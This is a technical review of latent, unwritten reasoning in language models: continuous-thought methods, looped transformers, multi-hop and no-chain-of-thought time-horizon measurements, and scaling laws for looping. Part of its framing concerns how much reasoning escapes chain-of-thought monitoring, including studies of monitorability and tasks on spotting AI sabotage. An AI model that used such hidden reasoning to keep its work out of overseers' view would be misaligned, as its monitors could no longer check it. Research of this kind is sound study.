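$$\text{superposition score} = \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})$$

The model's indecision between yes and no was low from the first thought on when scored with its usual answer format, so it had already settled on an answer. A separate probing prompt gave higher scores until the last thought, where they fell. The hidden states may therefore retain some support for the answer the model is about to reject. But being undecided between yes and no is much less than searching several lines of reasoning at once, and the researchers had selected questions on which the model wavered.

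### Chess moves with someone else's thoughts

Replacing a thought with zeros can also cause damage that has nothing to do with its content, because the model never meets such a vector in training. Kshirsagar compares several replacements in a chess model based on Qwen3-14B. It learned to explain a position in five written sections before choosing a move, and a Coconut-style curriculum then replaced the first two sections with four thoughts. Reinforcement learning afterwards rewarded legal and strong moves. These are the percentages of legal moves in 100 positions:

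| What fills the four thoughts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the thoughts with zeros made the model collapse, but their contents otherwise made no measurable difference. The thoughts were also almost the same for every position, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 between boards. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training improved the model's weights, and that the model doesn't use its thoughts when it chooses a move.

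The conclusion is convincing for this model, but the model is an odd choice for studying latent reasoning. It still writes three sections of analysis after its thoughts, and these could make up for anything the thoughts lack. When a third section was replaced, the share of legal moves fell to 19% and Kshirsagar stopped the curriculum. The model also matches the best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as a random legal move would, so there may be little chess reasoning for the thoughts to carry. Each version comes from a single training run.

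Results from mathematics differ. Kshirsagar cites Switch, a latent-reasoning model trained on maths problems. On only the problems it had solved with the help of its thoughts, Switch lost 9.5 points when random vectors of the usual size replaced the thoughts and 19 points when it skipped them. The content of the thoughts seems to matter more on tasks that need intermediate results, but nobody has run the same replacements on the same model across all these tasks.

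### The argument that thoughts must lose precision

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, offer a theoretical reason why Coconut does well on ProsQA and badly on maths. Choosing a token removes small errors. If the hidden state points roughly towards "30", the model writes exactly "30" and the next step starts clean. A continuous thought passes its error on. Suppose each thought adds random noise of variance σ² to each of its *d* numbers, and each step multiplies existing errors by *L*. After *M* thoughts, the expected squared error is

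$$E = \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2} \, d\sigma^2$$

In units of the noise that one thought adds, this gives:

| *L* | 3 thoughts | 6 thoughts | 12 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 4.5 | 18 | 178 |

The outcome depends almost entirely on *L*. When *L* is below 1, the error levels off, as it would in a loop that settles at a fixed point. The formula gives a worst case, because Zou and colleagues define *L* as the largest factor by which a step can stretch an error. The noise is also an assumption, since a trained network does the same calculation each time, apart from rounding, so the noise has to represent whatever imprecision the model has learned. In the matching theorem for written reasoning, small errors never change the result, but "small" there means too small to change the chosen token.

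The other half of the argument concerns exploration. Zou and colleagues measure certainty by the probability *I* of the likeliest next token. High certainty protects a choice from noise, since the likeliest token's logit then leads the next one's by at least log(*I*/(1 − *I*)), which is 4.6 at 99% and 0.4 at 60%. But it also takes the model further from considering all *B* valid options equally. The paper states a minimum for that distance:

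$$D_{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, p) \geq \log B + I \log I + (1-I)\log\frac{1-I}{B-1}$$

This holds only if the two distributions on the left are swapped. With ten options, one at 50% and the other nine equally likely, the distance as written is 0.37, below the supposed minimum of 0.51. The basic trade-off still holds after the correction, because a distribution can't be both concentrated and even.

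According to a third theorem, a model that learns from its own untrained thoughts will stay below the best possible performance. The theorem assumes that those thoughts are worse than ideal ones, which is already close to the conclusion. Coconut collapses without its curriculum, and this is better evidence that gradual replacement matters.

In Zou and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, even slight noise reduced Coconut's accuracy, while written reasoning held up until the noise was fairly strong. Noise affected Coconut less on ProsQA than on maths, which they attribute to exploratory tasks tolerating imprecise states. A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't need its thoughts on ProsQA. That would also undermine the theory's premise that continuous thoughts give an advantage in exploration, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe trace to training instead. The theory also attributes Coconut's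 weakness in maths to the lack of a step that removes errors from its thoughts. CODI's score on GSM8K is a problem for this explanation, because CODI has no such step either, yet with GPT-2 it matches written reasoning.

### Larger models and a looped alternative

CODI falls behind written reasoning in larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) compares several methods on GSM8K. The third column of scores is for CODI with SIM-CoT, which trains a separate decoder to recover each written step from the corresponding thought. The last column is for LOTUS, the paper's own model.

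| Base model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

Fan and colleagues say that no earlier latent method matches written reasoning on maths in models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap grows with model size. They attribute the gap to these methods producing thoughts one after another and giving them no clear targets to learn from.

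LOTUS changes both. It puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, one block for each step of a solution. The model then runs over all of them together, six times. If *E* stands for the learned vectors of the blank positions and *C* for the stored results of reading the question, then

$$h^{(t)} = f(E + h^{(t-1)} \mid C)$$

so that each iteration receives the blank positions' original vectors again, along with the previous state. This is a looped transformer whose loop covers only the padding. During training, each position must predict one token of the written solution after the last iteration, so the third position in the second block predicts the third token of step two. A second loss trains the model to answer from these states. In use, LOTUS never turns the states into text before answering.

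With the 3-billion-parameter model, LOTUS scores within 1.5 points of written reasoning, and its reasoning phase takes 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the written solutions are full sentences, LOTUS scores 68.1% and written reasoning scores 68.4%, and LOTUS is almost seven times as fast.

The number of iterations matters a great deal:

| Iterations | Trained with this number | Trained with six, run with this number |
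|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A model trained with two iterations does far worse than one that answers immediately (38.3%), perhaps because it has to write out a whole solution before it has run enough iterations to compute one. A model trained with six iterations does much better than the one trained with two, even when it stops after two, so training with more iterations also improves the weights. ARC Prize found something similar in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

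LOTUS is evidence against a general limit on reasoning without text, at least for short calculations. But all these models learned from the same set of school maths problems, and GSM8K solutions rarely exceed six steps. LOTUS sets aside a block for each step in advance, which would be difficult for a problem that might take anywhere from six to 600 steps.

### A thought is not an iteration

Both methods feed a hidden state back into the same weights, and in serial depth they can match exactly. A 32-layer model that produces six thoughts and then an answer runs about seven passes, or 224 layers, between one written token and the next. Looping all 32 layers seven times also gives 224. The hidden states end up in different places, though:

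| | Continuous thought | Loop iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Where the result goes | A new position in the sequence | The same position, in place of the old state |
| What later steps can use | Every earlier thought, through attention | Mainly the latest state |
| What it updates | One position | Every position in the loop |
| When it happens | Where written reasoning would be | Before each token |

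Because earlier thoughts remain available, a model can skip from the first thought to the last, as Li and colleagues observed. In a loop, the result of iteration 2 has to pass through iterations 3, 4 and 5 to affect iteration 6, unless the model stores it at another position or in a shared cache. A loop therefore more closely resembles a single forward pass of an ordinary model, where intermediate results also have to pass through the layers. Continuous thoughts are closer to written reasoning without the text. LOTUS combines features of both, with separate positions for the steps and a loop that refines them together.

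### Training on written steps

Coconut, CODI and LOTUS all learned from written solutions, which limits what they can show about models that learned hidden reasoning in other ways. Training encouraged their thoughts to stand in for particular steps, so finding 30 and 40 in the thoughts doesn't show that a model would use such steps without that training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this training may explain the readability they found, and that vocabulary readouts may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Huginn, which learned from ordinary text without step-by-step targets for its iterations, showed little sign of intermediate results under similar readouts.

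LOTUS allows a more direct comparison, because Fan and colleagues also trained a version of the 3-billion-parameter model only on the answer, without the loss that ties each position to a written token. It scored 63.3% on GSM8K, well above the 38.3% for immediate answers and about seven points below the full model. The padding and the loop evidently help even without a written solution to copy. But the written steps were harder to read from this version's hidden states. Its base model had probably seen plenty of worked maths in earlier training, so it isn't free of the influence of written steps either.

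Models trained on written steps are still useful for testing readouts, since researchers know roughly what a readout should find in them. A readout that misses the 30 in Coconut's thoughts is unlikely to find a similar value in a frontier model. Finding the 30 is an easy test, though, and the answer-only version of LOTUS would be a harder one.

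## How much large models work out without writing it down

A small looped model is useful as a proxy only if frontier models carry out several steps of reasoning before they write anything. Researchers usually test for this with multi-hop questions that the model has to answer immediately, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" A model that answers "Yoko Ono" without first writing "John Lennon" has either made both lookups internally or reached the answer another way.

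### Two lookups in one forward pass

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues traced how ordinary language models answer questions like this one. The models identified the intermediate entity, Lennon, in their early layers and formed the final answer in later layers. As in Kohli and colleagues' ordinary models, the second lookup fails if the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that store facts about him have run.

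Suppose a model with 12 layers stores the name of Lennon's wife in layer 8:

| Where the model finds Lennon | What happens next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | Layer 8 retrieves the fact | Ono |
| Layer 10 | Layer 8 has already run | Wrong |
| Layer 10, but a researcher copies the state back to layer 6 | Layer 8 runs again, now with Lennon in its input | Ono |

The last row shows Biran and colleagues' "back-patching" experiment, which copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one. For up to about two-thirds of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. That figure is generous, since they could try many pairs of layers per question and count any that worked. Still, it suggests that models often fail because they reach a fact they know at the wrong point in the stack. Back-patching also amounts to manually running one iteration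 of the loop that is built into a looped model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also found in 2024 that the second lookup was the weaker step. They had substantial evidence that models recalled the intermediate entity, and larger models did so more reliably. They had only moderate evidence that models then used this entity to find the answer, and that evidence was no stronger in larger models.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers followed the computation more closely with circuit tracing, which approximates a model with components that are easier to interpret and maps how they influence one another. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active and made Austin a more likely answer. Swapping the Texas components for California ones made the model answer Sacramento. An ordinary model can therefore pass the strictest test of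 similarity, in which changing an intermediate result changes the answer to match. But Haiku also had a route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so its answer came partly from reasoning and partly from association.

Haiku could plan ahead as well. When it was given the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", its components for "rabbit" were active at the end of that line, before it began the second. When the researchers suppressed these components, it wrote a second line that ended in "habit" instead. The plan affected the words leading up to the rhyme, but the model never wrote it down. The researchers got a satisfying account from circuit tracing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples show that such computations exist but not how common they are.

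### Questions that shortcuts can't answer

Most tests of large models score only the answers, and a model may get the right answer without making any hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could say "United States" because it has often seen her name and the country's in the same text, or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

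Another way to exclude shortcuts is to use invented facts, as Balesni and colleagues did in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that combined them. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was made up and they had known the other before fine-tuning.

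A lack of layers can't explain this, because the same model manages two lookups when one of the facts is familiar. A plausible explanation is that familiar facts appear in many contexts during pretraining and so get stored where a second lookup can reach them, while fine-tuning stores a new fact only where a single lookup uses it. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is right, small looped models are a misleading proxy for large ones here. Kohli and colleagues' looped models could combine two facts that had appeared only separately in training, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4o to succeed.

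In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("CoT" means chain of thought), Greenblatt combined real facts in ways a model is unlikely to have seen. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. He designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson instead of looking up who the 17th president was.

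GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Two later models did better, especially when a count from 1 to 300 followed the question:

| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops, with counting | 3 hops | 3 hops, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

At four hops, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt discarded responses that returned any reasoning, and he estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores.

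The numbers from 1 to 300 are filler tokens, which carry no information about the question. In an ordinary transformer, they add positions to compute at but no layers, so the longest possible chain of dependent steps stays almost the same. If Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are ordinary transformers, they must therefore have had enough layers for many of the questions they got wrong without filler. The extra positions may let them try several lookups at once, or give them another chance to make a lookup at the right depth.

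### A known fact in the wrong place

The models could recall most of the individual facts. Greenblatt tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. If each hop failed independently 0.3% of the time, the model would get 99% of three-hop questions right.

He also gave two models questions that differ by a single dependent lookup. The easier kind asks for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. The harder kind asks for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum:

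| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two recalled numbers | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Element with that atomic number | 36.0% | 7.3% |

(Gemini's prompt included filler tokens, and Opus's contained the question five times.) The model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. Both models usually get the sum right, and Opus 4.5 nearly always knows single facts like which element has a given atomic number. The large drop must therefore come mainly from having to recall a fact after computing something else.

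Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year, and repeated the problem. The model then answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The questions had the same structure as before, so the model had enough layers for at least three dependent lookups of this kind. A lookup in the prompt may take fewer layers than recalling a fact, but the result also fits Biran and colleagues' explanation, because attention can read the prompt at almost any depth, whereas a stored fact is available only in the layers that hold it.

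This matters when choosing a small model to study. Models that follow arrows listed in their prompt, like Sesodia and colleagues', do the kind of task that large models already do well. Kohli and colleagues' models have to recall every fact from their weights, which is closer to the task that is hard for large models.

### Minutes of human work

Counting hops works only for questions built out of hops. To compare models on a wider range of problems, researchers measure how long each problem takes a person and find the length at which the model, answering immediately, is right half the time. This length is the model's time horizon without written reasoning. The method assumes that success falls with the time *t* along a curve such as

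$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/t_{50})^{b}}$$

where *t*₅₀ is the horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon without chain of thought at 3.5 minutes on mathematics and found that horizons had been doubling every nine months. By that trend, the best models would have reached about seven minutes in September 2026. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that its testing time was limited and that the estimate may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

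A 2026 paper, *Think Fast*, covers more than mathematics. Its tasks range from chess puzzles and A-level exam questions to monitoring other AI systems for sabotage, and on most of them the model has to give its whole answer in a single token. GPT-5.5's horizon on these tasks was 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval from under one minute to 62. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* runs Astra on the same tasks and runs into a problem, which is that Astra gets at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. There are too few long tasks left for it to fail, so the fitted curve is almost flat, with *b* = 0.276. At that slope, doubling the length of a task from the 50% point lowers the chance of success only to 45%. The estimate then depends heavily on how the researchers treat the missing tasks:

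| Treatment | Horizon |
|---|---|
| The real single-token tasks only | 2.5 hours |
| Ten imaginary benchmarks added, 2 to 96 hours long, all scored as 0% | 18.7 minutes |
| Benchmarks with hardly any variation in success removed | 9.2 minutes |

The researchers settle on a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. They defend the imaginary benchmarks by arguing that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles and would surely fail longer versions. One reader objected that the data don't show that Astra would score zero on every task longer than two hours, and that it might well solve half of those between two and four hours. If that reader is right, the only safe conclusion is that the horizon is longer than eight minutes. Even that would be a large jump, since the same researchers had predicted in *Think Fast* that horizons might pass seven minutes by 2028.

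The individual scores are more informative than the overall estimate. These are the percentages of correct answers without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Stories about who believes what | 59 | 99 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| A-level questions, multiple choice | 81 | 89 |
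| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra makes no mistakes on the lookup chains, even at the maximum of ten hops. Many of its largest gains are on tasks with several dependent steps, whereas it gains only ten points on crosswords, which rely mostly on knowledge. Sudoku is an exception, since it also requires many dependent deductions but Astra barely improves at it. Looped models with a few million parameters solve most hard Sudokus after running for many iterations on the whole grid. Their tests and Astra's differ too much for a direct comparison, but whatever produced Astra's gains evidently didn't give it a similar general procedure for solving puzzles.

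### New questions for Astra

The possibility of contamination led Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, to write 24 questions of his own and put each to Astra and Sol at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 1,080 responses. The most revealing questions share an ending. Each concerns a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how many steps it takes to identify the city:

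| Description of the city | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one involves a fairly obscure fact, and Sol's at two to three. Some hops are harder than others. Astra's accuracy hardly drops when it has to get from Ulm to the Danube, but it falls by 42 points when it has to get from Einstein to Ulm. The model may recognise "the longest river flowing through Ulm" almost as another name for the Danube, much as it would recognise "the 17th US president". Each row is a single question asked repeatedly, so the percentages measure how reliably the model answers that question,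 not how well it does on questions of that length.

These results make it unlikely that contamination explains the whole jump, since nobody had published the questions before. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the factual questions that Astra gets wrong. The 30-minute horizon measured on competition mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how long a chain of recalled facts a model can follow.

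### LatentMathBench

Stored facts play almost no role in LatentMathBench, a test that one person built in the autumn of 2026. It gives the model a few variables with starting values and a long list of simple updates, and asks for the final value of one of them. The prompt tells the model to work out the intermediate results while it reads and to reply with a single number. After each update comes a comment such as "think: b is now ...", which gives the model a place in the text to compute the new value but doesn't state it. The published example begins like this:

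| Update | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| b = b − d | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| d = a + 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| b = b − c | 8 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| c = d − b | 8 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A model's horizon here is the number of updates at which it is right half the time. GPT-6 Astra's was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. None of Astra's responses used reasoning tokens. The author devised the test to see whether Astra might carry results from token to token through a shared attention cache. The scores can't confirm this, but they show that a model whose depth is officially within a factor of two of GPT-4's can follow far longer calculations than GPT-4 can.

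However, the number of updates overstates the number of dependent steps. The example has 20 updates and asks for d, but a late line sets d to b − 2, discarding its earlier value. Nine of the 20 updates have no effect on the answer. Among the other 11, the longest chain in which each update depends on the one before it is only eight updates long. A model that reads the whole list at once could skip the irrelevant lines and do some of the others in parallel.

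A model can also guess. The updates include division rounded down, which turns most pairs of small numbers into 0, 1 or 2, so a model that has lost track can still narrow down the result. Astra seemed to use such tricks on long lists with a single variable, so the author wrote two new versions. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or. With these operations any result remains possible, and with only one variable every update depends on the last. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led the others by roughly a factor of three.

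The threefold lead is better evidence of serial computation than the original fourfold lead. But it still comes from an experiment by one person, who could test few models from other companies because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests to its newest Claude models.

### Depth

Depth is the most obvious explanation for longer horizons, and it is also what a loop adds. From a comparison of open-weight models, the researchers behind *Think Fast* estimated that 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's horizon. If this held generally, the horizon *H* would grow with the number of layers *L* as

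$$\frac{H_2}{H_1} = 2^{\log(L_2/L_1)/\log 1.3} \approx \left(\frac{L_2}{L_1}\right)^{2.6}$$

and twice the layers would give about six times the horizon. Going from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9 would take about 2.3 times the layers. Redwood Research thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, so greater depth could account for the whole jump.

The researchers aren't very confident in the figure of 1.3, however, because their comparison had several confounders. Deeper open models also tend to be wider, and newer ones have often had more and better training, so some of the effect attributed to layers probably comes from these other differences.

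Redwood Research finds that depth doubles every three to four years at the current growth in training computation. By the formula, this would double horizons every 14 to 18 months, but Greenblatt found that they doubled every nine months over the longer trend. Even with this estimate, which probably overstates the effect of depth, something else must account for a third to a half of the growth. The LatentMathBench scores also suggest that depth isn't the only factor, since Sol's horizon was nearly twice GPT-4's although Sol is plausibly no deeper.

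Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini allows a cleaner test of added depth. Going from one pass to three multiplied the horizon of its research version by 2.3. If that version has the same layout as the released model, the extra passes doubled the number of layers it ran, and the gain was well below the factor of six from the open-model comparison. The tasks and models differ, so the shortfall could have several causes. Repeated layers may lengthen the horizon less than new ones do, or the open-model comparison may overstate the effect of depth.

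### Width and parallel work

Larger models are usually wider as well as deeper. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) increased depth and width together in a series of models whose pretraining computation spanned a factor of 100. The researchers expected larger models to do more of their reasoning internally because they spend more computation on each token. At similar levels of ability, a smaller model that wrote more was often easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote less. This fits the expectation, but it doesn't show whether depth or width was responsible, and the researchers trained each model only once.

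A wider model can hold more intermediate results at once, and can probably recall more facts in parallel. This should help most with tasks such as adding several recalled numbers. Greenblatt found that models do better at adding *N* recalled numbers than at following *N* hops, but the difference was smaller than he had expected, so recalling many things at once is hard for them too.

Looping does not make a model wider. A small model can partly compensate by using extra positions. LOTUS uses 150 blank positions for this, and filler tokens do the same for an ordinary model. On competition mathematics, adding 500 filler tokens raised the score of Astra, a frontier model, from 77% to about 89%. Parallel work therefore contributes to unwritten reasoning in frontier models too, and a looped model without padding would not include this parallel work.

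### Knowledge and where the layers keep it

Astra may do better than Sol at multi-hop questions partly because it recalls more facts, or recalls the same facts more reliably. When Greenblatt restricted his two-hop questions to more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% with no change to the model. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because the restricted set left out facts about award winners, which it seems to recall unusually well. A small looped model can't reproduce the effect of greater knowledge, because looping doesn't increase the number of facts its weights can hold.

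Subramani suggests that looping may be especially good for hidden multi-step reasoning because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers and brings back more than one token's worth of information each time. This fits what Biran and colleagues achieved by copying states back. If Astra loops, looping would also explain how it gained so many hops without being much deeper than GPT-4. But if the benefit came only from better access to stored facts, Astra's lead should be greatest on recalled facts and small on tasks like LatentMathBench, where everything is in the prompt. Its lead is large on both, so better access can't be the whole explanation.

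### Training

According to Subramani, OpenAI says that Astra reasons more without text because it is more intelligent, not because of recurrence or any training against written reasoning. He objects that this leaves out the mechanism, since something specific must let the model retrieve more facts and do more with them before it answers. The objection is fair, but training could produce such a mechanism. A model might learn to store facts in several layers, combine steps, or start working on a problem while still reading it. OpenAI says in the system card that Astra's written reasoning is shorter and that the model seems to have less need to verbalise its reasoning. Any of these changes would have that effect, and so would a loop.

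Newer models aren't always better at this. Claude Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, on the two- and three-hop questions, although Opus 4.5 almost always got the individual facts right. Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of the two models, so the cause could be width, depth or a change in training.

Training is also the hardest of these factors to reproduce in a small model. The looped models that follow chains of arrows or facts were trained on very large numbers of such chains. A frontier model learns mostly from ordinary text and from reinforcement learning where it can write down its steps, so it may rarely need to follow a long chain without writing it down. To reproduce these conditions, researchers would have to train a small looped model on the same kind of mixture and then test it on multi-hop questions it had not been trained on.

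## Does looping keep its advantage as models grow?

Most of the looped models in these experiments have fewer than four billion parameters. Their results apply to much larger models only if looping has about the same effect at every size. Researchers have begun to measure how the effect changes with size, and their findings depend on what they hold constant.

### More layers or more iterations

A model that runs 20 layers per token can store 20 different layers, or store fewer and repeat some of them. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much a repeated layer is worth compared with a new one. All their models run 20 layers. The first two and last two are outside the loop, and the 16 in between are either all different or a smaller block run two, four or eight times.

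They started from a standard scaling law, which predicts a model's error on new text from its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*. They then replaced *N* with an effective number of parameters:

$$\text{error} = E + A \, (N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

Here *N*<sub>once</sub> is the number of parameters outside the loop, *N*<sub>rec</sub> is the number inside it, and *r* is the number of iterations. Repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0. The best fit across 116 training runs was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

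With four iterations, the model stores four layers outside the loop and four inside. Together they are worth 4 + 4<sup>0.46</sup> × 4, or about 11.6 ordinary layers:

| Iterations | Layers stored | Layers run | Worth in ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 |

Looping makes the eight stored layers more useful, but the same amount of computation could run 20 different layers. (These counts leave out the small layer that feeds the input back into the loop.) In the researchers' example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four iterations predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

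This penalty changed little with size. At the best model size for each training budget, models with four iterations had an error 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than ordinary models, or about 5% to 8% higher in perplexity. The researchers then trained one model of each kind with about 20 times the largest of these budgets. The ordinary model had about 1.1 billion parameters, and the gap was 0.061 nats.

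But text prediction depends heavily on knowledge, which looping does little to improve. On maths word problems and reasoning primitives, Schwethelm and colleagues found no differences larger than the variation between runs. We therefore can't tell from their law whether looping's advantage in reasoning lasts as models grow.

The value of φ also depends on how the model is built and trained. Backpropagating through only the later iterations lowered φ to 0.38, while carrying two parallel residual streams from one iteration to the next raised it to 0.65. A block run four times is worth about 1.7 different blocks in the first case and 2.5 in the second, compared with 1.9 in the standard design. Huginn was trained by backpropagating through only the later iterations, so it may gain less from each iteration than a looped model could.

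### When the number of parameters is fixed

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same training text. Their looped models run the middle third of their layers eight times, so they run 3.3 times as many layers per token. Core is an average over a set of benchmarks:

| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, looped | Reduction | Core, ordinary | Core, looped |
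|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 11.3% | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 8.2% | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 4.5% | 22.4 | 25.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 4.4% | 25.5 | 28.4 |

As the models grow, looping improves perplexity by less, but its gain on Core rises from one point to three. Looping also closes more of the Core gap to the next larger ordinary model, from 23% at 140 million parameters to 87.5% at 770 million. However, the later gaps are easier to close because the steps between sizes shrink from 2.6 times the parameters to 1.7 times.

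Prairie and colleagues also asked how to spend a fixed training budget when the number of parameters can't change. More iterations per token leave less computation for reading more text. The best number of iterations grew roughly as the 0.40 power of the budget, and the best amount of text as the 0.78 power. Ten times the budget therefore calls for about 2.5 times the iterations and six times the text. (These multiply to more than ten partly because the layers outside the loop cost the same however often it runs.)

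Looping doesn't pay at every budget:

| Parameters | Training compute (10<sup>18</sup> operations) | Best number of iterations | Core, looped | Core, one pass and more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140 million | 16 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| 140 million | 64 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 32 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370 million | 64 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370 million | 128 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

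A model of a given size benefits from looping once it has trained on a lot of text, and the larger model needed a larger training budget to reach that point. This is compatible with Schwethelm and colleagues' result because the two results compare looping with different alternatives. Adding layers is usually better than looping if there is room to store more parameters, but if there isn't, looping may help more than training on more text. Prairie and colleagues fitted their scaling laws only at 140 and 370 million parameters, and they say that much larger models remain untested.

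### Reasoning and knowledge at larger sizes

The largest direct comparison is in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* by Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 28 stored layers and 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. The looped version below runs its middle 12 layers eight times and the other 16 once, which is equivalent to a depth of 112 layers. The large ordinary model has 112 different layers and 2.9 billion parameters.

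| | 28 layers | Looped | 112 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |

Saunshi and colleagues found the same division between facts and calculation. The looped model here scored between the two ordinary ones on all ten benchmarks, so it never beat the deeper one, which used the same amount of computation.

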